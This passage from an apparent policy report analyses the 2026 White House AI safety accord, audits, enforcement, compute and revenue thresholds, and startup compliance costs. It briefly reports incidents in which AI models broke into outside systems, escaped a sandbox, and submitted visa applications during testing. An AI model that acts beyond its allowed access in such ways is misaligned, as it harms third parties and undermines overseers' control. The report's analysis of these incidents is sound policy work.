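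None of these designs would give the labs the predictability they wanted in June unless Congress also limited the government's other powers. Otherwise, a lab could pass every test an industry regulator set and still have to withdraw its model overnight. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls the export controls on Anthropic's models a "kill switch" and argues that officials would keep using it to get around any new framework. It proposes holding export-control decisions to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation.

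## Voluntary pledges made with the White House

The White House settled for a pledge after its plan for an AI regulator stalled. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Biden administration had secured a longer list of promises in 2023, and researchers have since checked how many of those the companies could show they had kept.

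### The two pledges compared

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The 2026 signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. All but xAI had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon sent leaders to the 2026 signing but did not join.

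The 2023 duties in the table come from the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The 2026 duties come from *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), with the dates the companies agreed to in December.

| Duty | Who judges compliance | Deadline | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: Test models, partly with independent experts | Nobody named | Before release | Through the public reports below | None |
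| 2023: Share information on risks with industry, governments and researchers | Nobody named | None | Not required | None |
| 2023: Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Nobody named | None | Not required | None |
| 2023: Help outsiders find and report security flaws | Nobody named | None | Not required | None |
| 2023: Develop ways to mark AI-generated content | Nobody named | None | Not required | None |
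| 2023: Report on models' abilities, limits and suitable uses | Nobody named | None | Required | None |
| 2023: Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias | Nobody named | None | Not required | None |
| 2023: Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer | Nobody named | None | Not required | None |
| 2026: Run internal controls on frontier models | The company's own team and an external auditor | Process by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | The process only | None |
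| 2026: Set up an internal team to check the controls | A board committee | 31 December 2026 | No duty reported | None |
| 2026: Hire an external auditor or evaluator | A board committee | Hire by 31 December 2026, no date to finish | No duty reported | None |
| 2026: Have an independent board committee oversee the work | Nobody named | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | No duty reported | None |
| 2026: Meet the other signatories to set standards | Nobody named | "Regularly" | No duty reported | None |

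The accord is much narrower than the 2023 commitments, with nothing on bias, marking AI-generated content or public reporting. But it gives somebody the job of checking, and it covers models during training as well as after release. The 2023 promise on testing covered only what a company did before release, and several of the 2026 break-ins happened while labs were testing their models internally.

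The 2023 commitments also excluded every model that customers were already using. The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the main study of compliance. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had kept its promises. They accepted only material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

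The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The results for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use it for | 15 |
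| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped to sell the product. Every developer wants customers to know what its model can do. Few customers ask whether an employee could steal the weights, and 11 of the 16 companies published nothing that counted towards protecting them. The average for that commitment was about 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the company scores it reports are too low to produce that average.)

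The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is misleading. Half the companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark and got full credit. The other half averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' businesses already fitted the pledge better, and the individual scores support this. Six of the seven July signers are large developers in the Frontier Model Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, so signing early does not seem to have made much difference by itself.

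These scores measure disclosure, which is only a rough guide to conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept a promise without disclosing it and scored zero. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge.

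The two scorers disagreed at first on about a quarter of the answers, largely because the commitments were vague. An official trying to enforce them would have had the same trouble. In 2024, MIT Technology Review did a smaller check, which Wang and colleagues summarise, based on replies from six of the first seven signers. It found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

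The researchers recommend that future pledges specify what counts as fulfilment, fit each company's role in the industry and let the public check the results. A company might, for example, publish a report six months after signing.

### How the 2026 accord came about

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) gave the first account of the accord's origin, and *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) combines that account with later reporting by Politico. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before the signing, and the idea came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives.

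Huang helped win support among the executives Trump had invited to lunch. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Nobody has published the earlier drafts, so it isn't possible to tell who added or removed what.

*Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump sat between Huang and Musk at the lunch on 29 September. Trump told reporters afterwards that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. That morning he had promised not to limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails".

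A voluntary accord suited Zuckerberg better than the national regulator he had opposed, which is some evidence of intent under the three-part capture test. But the order to create a regulator was already in trouble, so the accord may have filled a gap rather than replaced a stricter rule. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders had asked for binding rules, also signed.

### The four commitments

The accord is only 308 words long, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Its main part sets out four layers of control, arranged much like a bank's checks on financial risk.

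The pledges build on internal controls. A company should monitor what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. The hacking clause responds to a series of incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

A separate internal team then checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. The team can find a danger but fail to get anyone to act on it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In October, three researchers who said OpenAI had fired them complained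 that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work.

The external auditor or evaluator gives a second opinion on whether the controls work. An independent board committee receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors. This reporting would help in a case like OpenAI's, because warnings would reach directors even if executives ignored them. It would help less at a company with a dominant owner, such as Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who displease him.

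The four layers check whether a company follows its own rules, but each company decides how strict those rules are. None of the layers includes a level of danger at which a company must stop. If a company's rules allow its models to help attackers a good deal, an auditor could still truthfully report that the controls work as designed.

The accord is a modest improvement by the standards Wang and colleagues recommend. Its duties suit companies that train frontier models better than the 2023 list suited a software firm such as Adobe. But the accord doesn't define success much more precisely, and the public may never see the audits.

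### The task force and the December dates

The administration assigned the follow-up to its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. The vice-chairs are Emil Michael of the Defense Department, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

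Officials had already extended the accord beyond its reported terms by then. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The department had processed none of them. The next day the task force said that AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. They cited the labs' agreement with Trump, although accounts of the accord mention no duty to report incidents to the government, and they named no penalty.

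This was probably the accord's first practical effect. Officials used a voluntary agreement as grounds for a demand that a company selling to the government would find hard to refuse. It also repeated a problem from June, when labs had to respond to government demands without knowing the rules.

The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on some:

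- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting its controls in place. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must also draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company has minimum standards for its internal controls, and its board committee meets to review compliance.

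The companies committed only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without receiving an audit report.

The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the minimum standards are due, even though auditors need standards to measure a company against. It isn't clear whether all six companies will share those standards or each will write its own.

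Even the auditor's job has become less clear. Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but the December statement says the auditor will "monitor model safety". If that means watching the models day to day, the auditor would become one of the controls and could no longer judge those controls from outside.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord does not define an independent auditor, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a critical gap. She argues that under the present text, two developers could fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and their customers could not tell which to trust.

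Desai gives two examples of what could go wrong. A firm might help design a lab's controls and then be hired to assess them, so an unfavourable report would criticise the firm's own work. Or an auditor might agree to examine only a few minor risks and find no problems. The lab could then advertise a favourable audit, which customers could mistake for a judgement on the whole system.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the lab, published methods and an outside review of their work. She also wants every report to state what the auditor left out. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it customers and exclude some of its rivals. Her interest doesn't weaken the examples, though, because the same conflicts have caused trouble in accounting.

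In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit and set up a public board to inspect the auditors.

AI audits have no such inspector. The labs' planned standards body might certify auditors, but a certificate from a group that the labs founded would not show that the auditors are independent of the labs. The accord's board committees could help by choosing the auditor instead of leaving the choice to the executives who run the controls.

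A yearly audit, like those used in accounting, would also miss most new models. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in the autumn, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". Desai describes one new scheme for AI agents that combines a conventional audit with quarterly technical tests, but even that may be too slow for a frontier lab.

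### What a pledge can do without a regulator

A company's promise to the White House is not legally enforceable on its own, but a public promise can still have consequences through consumer law, investors, reputation and later legislation.

The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers, even if no law required the company to make the claim. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it. The settlement included a binding order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC has also brought cases over false claims about AI products, such as a "robot lawyer" that could not do a lawyer's work. States also have laws against deceiving consumers.

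A vague pledge is a poor basis for such a case. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company had not "prioritised" research on societal risks, and breaking a promise does not prove that the company lied when it made it. A claim to have passed an independent audit is much more specific and easier to disprove. The accord could therefore become more enforceable as companies report their progress, unless their lawyers advise them to publish less.

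It is also uncertain whether the FTC would want to act. Its chair helps lead the task force that negotiated the dates. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI. He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, so he may just have been thinking of criminals who misuse AI.

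Investors can sue if a company's false statement about something important led them to pay too much for its shares. In the United States they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and courts tend to dismiss suits over vague optimism. The SEC can also punish false claims. In 2024 two investment advisers paid it a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia all have public shareholders who could sue over a false report of compliance with the accord.

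It is unclear whether anyone has taken legal action over either pledge under consumer or securities law. The class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in relies on a Californian law against unauthorised access to computers. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by saying its models acted autonomously, an argument that does not depend on a safety pledge. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because nobody knows which laws apply to harm caused by chatbots.

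Reputation has had a clearer role. Wang and colleagues publicly ranked companies on the 2023 commitments, and a company near the bottom can improve its score just by publishing more. This pressure depends on outsiders having information to compare companies, so it will be weaker under the accord if audit reports go only to directors.

Later legislation has the best record of turning promises into duties, though that record is short. The White House presented the 2023 commitments as a step towards an executive order and a law. The order, issued that October, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. That duty ended when Trump revoked the order, and Congress never passed the law. The companies had said they would keep their 2023 promises until regulation covered the same subjects, so those promises formally remain in effect.

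The accord's signatories also agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but that they would carry them out regardless. Little suggests that Congress will act soon. Johnson told reporters after the lunch that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive".

Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". His argument has some merit. The six signatories include Meta, which had opposed a regulator, and Anthropic, which wanted one, and within ten weeks they had agreed on dates missing from the original text. Companies that already have auditors and board committees would also find a later law easier to follow. Robinson objects that the accord is "no substitute for hard law" and leaves companies a lot of freedom.

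These positions conflict only if the accord delays a law. Sacks treated the signing as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", which leaves little reason to go further. Amodei called it only "a start" and said that how to address AI's risks was still under discussion. Two months after signing, he published his plan for binding legislation.

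## Startups, compliance costs and size thresholds

Unlike a voluntary pledge, a binding law has to specify which companies it applies to. The six signatories of the White House accord can all afford auditors. Most AI companies are much smaller, and critics of safety laws often argue that small companies would suffer most. That argument is weaker against the American state laws, because they regulate very large models and most startups never train one.

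### Which rules reach which startups

A few startups train large models from scratch. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. A more typical startup pays to use Claude or GPT, or adapts an open-weight model, and sells software for one task, such as screening job applicants.

| Law | Startup that trains its own large model | Startup that builds on another company's model |
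|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Covered if training took over 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million | Covered only if it adapted a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost over $10 million |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Basic duties above 10^26 operations, full duties if revenue is also over $500 million | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Same two levels as SB 53 | Not covered |
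| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Covered, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Usually not covered, unless its changes use over a third of the original training computation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Covered if it sells a high-risk product | Covered if it sells a high-risk product |

Whether the state laws apply depends on how a company trained a model, while the EU's high-risk rules depend on what a product does. A ten-person company that sells hiring software in Europe will have high-risk duties from December 2027, even if it has never trained a model. The same company has no duties under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). That law counts only the computing that a developer used itself, so a startup that spends $50,000 adapting an enormous open-weight model does not become a frontier developer.

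SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that rent out computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, whereas SB 53 and RAISE apply only to developers. Some startups feared that SB 1047 would lead large developers to stop publishing open-weight models, because a developer could have been held responsible for what others did with them.

A safety law can cause a startup to lose a supplier even if the law doesn't cover the startup itself. When the government's export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, any product that depended on those models immediately needed a replacement model. For many startups, such interruptions are probably a bigger regulatory risk than their own compliance costs.

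### The fixed-cost argument

Suppose that safety tests, paperwork and an outside audit cost $2 million a year, whatever the size of the company.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% |

The smallest company in the table pays a share 500 times as large as the largest company's. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, that money could otherwise employ ten engineers, perhaps a large part of the small company's technical staff.

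A company with $20 million in revenue rarely has to run a frontier lab's tests. If it does train a frontier model, it must have much more money than its revenue suggests. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about 70 million hours to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that run costs about $140 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. Compliance would add less than 1.5% to that figure.

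The argument is much stronger when a law imposes duties on companies that only adapt models. Their development costs may be small, so a $2 million test could cost more than developing the product. If every adapted model needs its own test, the cost also rises with the number of models. David Sacks raises this objection to applying frontier rules to custom business models.

### What the EU AI Act might cost

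The best-known estimates of compliance costs under the EU AI Act date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The Centre for European Policy Studies, ICF and Wavestone prepared one set for the European Commission. They assumed an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and calculated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €29,000 a year, or 17% of the development cost, if the company had done none of the work before. A company without a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

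The Commission's impact assessment put the costs for the same kind of system lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy technology regulation, estimated that a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system could pay much more, up to €400,000, and lose 40% of its profit, which implies a profit of €1 million before those costs. It put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years.

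Most of the disagreement comes from the assumptions. The Center's €400,000 estimate includes the whole cost of a new quality management system, which a medical device company, for example, would already have. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies also objected to the €31 billion estimate, replying that their 17% applied only to high-risk systems, a small minority of the market, and only to companies starting from nothing.

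Even the Commission's contractors partly support the fixed-cost argument. For a hiring-software startup with €2 million in revenue, the set-up cost they estimate would be 10% to 17% of annual sales. All of these estimates are projections, because the high-risk duties have not started and nobody could price compliance with harmonised standards that did not exist.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, and officials can check the figure without testing the model. The thresholds also exempt nearly every startup.

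Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which objected to fixed thresholds. As the law firm Farella Braun + Martel summarises the objection, such thresholds can miss a small model that helps people write malware and cover a large one that only analyses business data. SB 53 still kept the 10^26 threshold.

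That choice was tested in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A LessWrong commenter points out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

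Most Claude models released in 2026 were therefore not "frontier models" under California law. SB 53 still covers Anthropic if it has trained, or started to train, any model above the threshold, but many of the duties apply model by model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical incidents that involve one. Anthropic had no legal duty to do either for most of its 2026 releases. It publishes safety reports voluntarily, but a less careful company could release an equally capable model without publishing a report.

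The gap will widen if training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. In two years, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could take only about 10^25. A fixed threshold would exempt the new model, although it would be just as dangerous.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more of these models, but also more companies. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. This is a better design than a fixed threshold, but it requires officials who can judge what a model can do. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

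A better size threshold would not fix every gap. OpenAI is far above SB 53's threshold, yet KQED reports that the law did not require it to tell the state about its models' break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 generally requires a report only when someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic, and the models were also taking part in a safety evaluation.

### Revenue and spending thresholds

SB 53 has a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. Every developer above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and regularly update the state on risks from internal use.

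The bill originally had no revenue threshold. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added one of $100 million to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". According to an Assembly analysis that September, lawmakers later made two concessions to the bill's opponents. They raised the threshold, which ended up at $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

The higher threshold did not help the smallest startups, because a company with $20 million in revenue was already exempt from the heavier duties. It could help only companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million that trained models using more than 10^26 operations, and there were probably very few of those in 2025. Dropping the audits helped the largest labs much more, even though protecting startups is the more appealing reason to weaken a bill.

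Revenue is also a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. Safe Superintelligence could spend billions of dollars from investors on training and still have only the basic duties if its revenue stayed below the threshold. A company whose revenue rose from $100 million to $1 billion in a year would have only the basic duties until the next January. However, SB 53 counts the revenue of any company that controls the developer, so a large corporation cannot avoid the threshold by training its models in a subsidiary.

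A spending threshold would cover a rich lab that has no sales. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 used $100 million in computing costs. But the threshold becomes less useful as computing gets cheaper. If a new chip did twice as much work for the same $2 an hour, the $140 million training run would cost $70 million and fall outside the rule, even though the model would be no safer. Spending is also harder to check than revenue, especially when a lab uses its own chips or gets discounts from an investor.

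New York eventually set its size threshold at $500 million in revenue too. All frontier developers there will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and large ones will also have to register and publish a safety framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar Illinois law also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law.

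These thresholds may not last. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need another law. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for "all AI companies" and independent testing throughout training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but if lawmakers applied them to every AI company, a startup that adapts other companies' models would have duties that California has not so far imposed on it.

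### Lighter duties for small firms

The EU AI Act does not exempt a small company from the main high-risk requirements, because a biased hiring tool can harm applicants however few people built it. Instead, the Act makes some of the work cheaper:

- Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for their technical documents.
- They pay reduced fees for assessments, in line with their size.
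- They get priority in regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop a product under officials' guidance, normally for free.
- Microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, can use a simpler quality management system.
- A small company's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, while a large company's is the higher.

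The limit on fines is generous to startups. For most high-risk violations, their maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so a startup with €2 million in turnover would pay at most €60,000. But the limit doesn't help a startup that obeys the law. It still has to manage risks, document its data, keep records and arrange human oversight, and those tasks probably cost more than filling in the form.

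Lighter legal duties may also do little for startups if customers demand more than the law requires. A bank that buys hiring software is responsible for how it uses the software, so it may ask a startup for the same evidence that it expects from Microsoft. Companies can also lose the concessions as they grow. In the proposal that led to the 2026 amendments, the Commission sought to extend several concessions to companies with up to 750 staff, partly to make that loss less abrupt.

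SB 53's two levels of duties are a reasonable compromise for frontier models, but the law may reserve the wrong duties for high-revenue developers. A lab with little revenue and a very dangerous model has to report an incident after people are hurt but does not have to publish how it will prevent one. Requiring a short risk assessment from every developer above the compute threshold would cost little compared with a $140 million training run.

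### What it costs to help write a standard

A startup could reduce its future costs by helping to write the standards, but taking part is expensive. As an illustration, suppose an engineer who costs €120,000 a year spends one day a week on a European committee and makes six trips a year at €1,500 each. The time costs €24,000 a year and the travel €9,000, so three years of drafting cost about €100,000 before any membership fees. Online meetings would reduce the travel, but in a ten-person company the committee work would still take 2% of all staff time.

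Fees vary because companies join through national standards bodies, some of which charge for a committee seat. Under EU law, these bodies are supposed to make participation easier for small companies, for example by offering free or cheaper access and free copies of drafts. The EU also helps fund Small Business Standards, an association that sends experts to committees on behalf of small companies, and StandICT.eu, a project that gives grants to individual experts. This support covers some of the costs, but a startup whose engineer receives a grant still loses the work that engineer would otherwise have done.

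The cheapest way for an American startup to take part is to submit written comments on a NIST draft, which is free and open to anyone. But comments take time to write, and officials may find it easier to deal with one association than with hundreds of small companies. Several groups now offer to speak for startups in Washington. One is the AI Coalition, which a conference company and a venture firm launched in 2025 with help from Representative Jay Obernolte, a leading Republican on AI, according to Axios' *AI startups find a D.C. advocate in Obernolte* (2025). It offers quarterly meetings and trips to meet officials in Washington at "startup-friendly prices", AiNews reports.

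### Who speaks for startups

An association for startups may depend on companies that are not startups. The American Innovators Network describes itself as the first group to focus only on small technology startups. Its five named partners at launch in April 2025 included two prominent investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. A year later it had more than 30 partners, still a tiny fraction of American AI startups. The technology writer Anil Dash (2026) makes a similar point about New York's trade groups, arguing that one founded by companies such as Google and Meta will differ from one with 100,000 individual members.

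Investors and startups often want the same things, such as low costs and easy access to models. But an investor with shares in a hundred companies may be happy with a rule that ruins five of them and helps the rest. Some investors also own shares in frontier labs.

A letter signed by individual companies is better evidence of what startups want than an association's claim to represent them. On 22 July 2026, nearly 200 companies asked the Trump administration, in a letter sent through the new Little Tech Association, not to ban Chinese open-weight models. The White House was considering restrictions after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights. The signatories warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

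A Chinese translation of the letter, in Sina's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026), shows that it did not oppose every safety rule. The companies proposed that:

- developers should stay free to publish weights unless the government can show that publication adds a substantial risk that narrower safeguards cannot address;
- services that host the largest models could check customers, keep logs and limit use;
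- foreign-controlled models could face stricter rules in government and critical infrastructure;
- any lasting restriction should have a clear legal basis and public, objective standards.

The last request is more demanding than it sounds, because the White House was then preparing a review framework that it kept secret. The second request would move much of the work from startups to the companies that host models for them. That is convenient for the signatories, but it is also practical, because a hosting company can refuse a suspicious customer.

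The letter cites a survey in which nearly half of the responding Y Combinator founders ran most of their products' AI work on open-weight models. Most used American hosting companies or their own hardware, so Chinese model developers would not normally receive their customers' data. The survey supports the claim that many startups depend on open-weight models, but it is weaker evidence that they need Chinese ones, because American and European companies also release such models.

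The signatories are not a random sample either. The two best known are Y Combinator, an investor, and Proton, a Swiss privacy company founded in 2014. A startup that trains its own open-weight models might gain from a ban on Chinese competitors, and one that sells only products built on Claude might not care. The letter is good evidence that a sizeable group of startups wanted to keep cheap models. It gives officials little evidence of what startups think of safety tests for frontier labs or audits of high-risk products, because signing it did not mean supporting or opposing either.

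Two days later a second letter made a broader case for open-weight models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator alongside Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a longer list from Microsoft adds Amazon. "Little tech" and several of the largest technology companies agreed on this question. The clearest division was between companies that want cheap models widely available and labs that sell access to closed ones.

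### When a standard helps a startup sell

A startup with no reputation can gain more from a trusted safety standard than a famous company can. A cautious buyer may choose Microsoft only because the buyer cannot tell whether the startup's product is safe, and a credible certificate could solve that problem.

A shared standard can also replace many separate checks. Suppose ten customers each send a startup their own security and safety questions, and answering each set costs $20,000 in staff time. If all ten accepted one $80,000 audit instead, the startup would save $120,000. With only three customers, the audit would cost $20,000 more than answering their questions. Shared standards therefore help most once a startup has several customers that require such checks.

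The best evidence on how certification affects sales comes from older standards. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King's *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006) followed American factories for 11 years. Certified factories grew faster after certification, and better operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble getting information about suppliers, as one would expect if the certificate reassured buyers. David Levine and Michael Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared nearly 1,000 certified Californian companies with similar uncertified ones. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales grew faster.

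These results are encouraging for AI startups but not conclusive. Companies choose when to seek a certificate, and some may seek one because they already expect to grow. ISO 9000 was also well established, while ISO/IEC 42001, the main certifiable standard for managing AI, appeared only in December 2023. Much of the survey evidence that AI buyers want certificates comes from companies that sell audits or compliance software. No published study appears to compare AI startups' sales before and after certification.

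In Europe the benefit could be more direct, because the presumption of conformity saves a startup legal costs that a large company could easily afford. Late standards therefore hurt small companies more, provided the finished standard is cheap enough to buy and simple enough for a small team to follow.

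## Venture investors in the making of AI rules

A venture fund benefits when a certificate wins more customers for a startup it partly owns. But the fund judges a safety rule by its effect on the whole portfolio. Some investors have spent heavily to keep AI rules light, while others have signed a safety pledge drafted with advice from the US Commerce Department.

### What a fund gains and loses

Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups. Ten fail, nine return $10 million each, and one returns $510 million. The fund has tripled its money, and 85% of its proceeds came from one company. A rule that took $500,000 off the value of every stake would cost the fund at most $10 million, while one that cut the winner's value by a tenth would cost it $51 million. Nobody knows at the start which company will win, so investors also tend to dislike rules that restrict who can enter a market.

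Timing also matters because funds usually have to return money to their backers after about ten years. A fund that triples its money in eight years earns about 15% a year. If slow approvals delay the sale of its companies by two years, that return falls to about 12%, whereas harm that appears after the sale costs the fund nothing.

Most of the damage from a dangerous product falls on people other than the company's investors. Suppose a startup's product has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and a fund's one-fifth stake in the company is worth $10 million. A $1 million safety test that halves the risk saves the public $25 million on average. The fund cannot lose more than its stake, so the test saves it only about $50,000, while its share of the cost is $200,000. An investor who cared only about returns would skip the test unless a law, an insurer or a customer required it.

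Customers often want products they can trust, an adviser to an investors' group told Fortune (2023). A fund can profit from rules directly if it has invested in companies like Credo AI, which sells software for checking that AI systems comply with policies. A fund with most of its money in one frontier lab might welcome a rule that burdens the lab's challengers.

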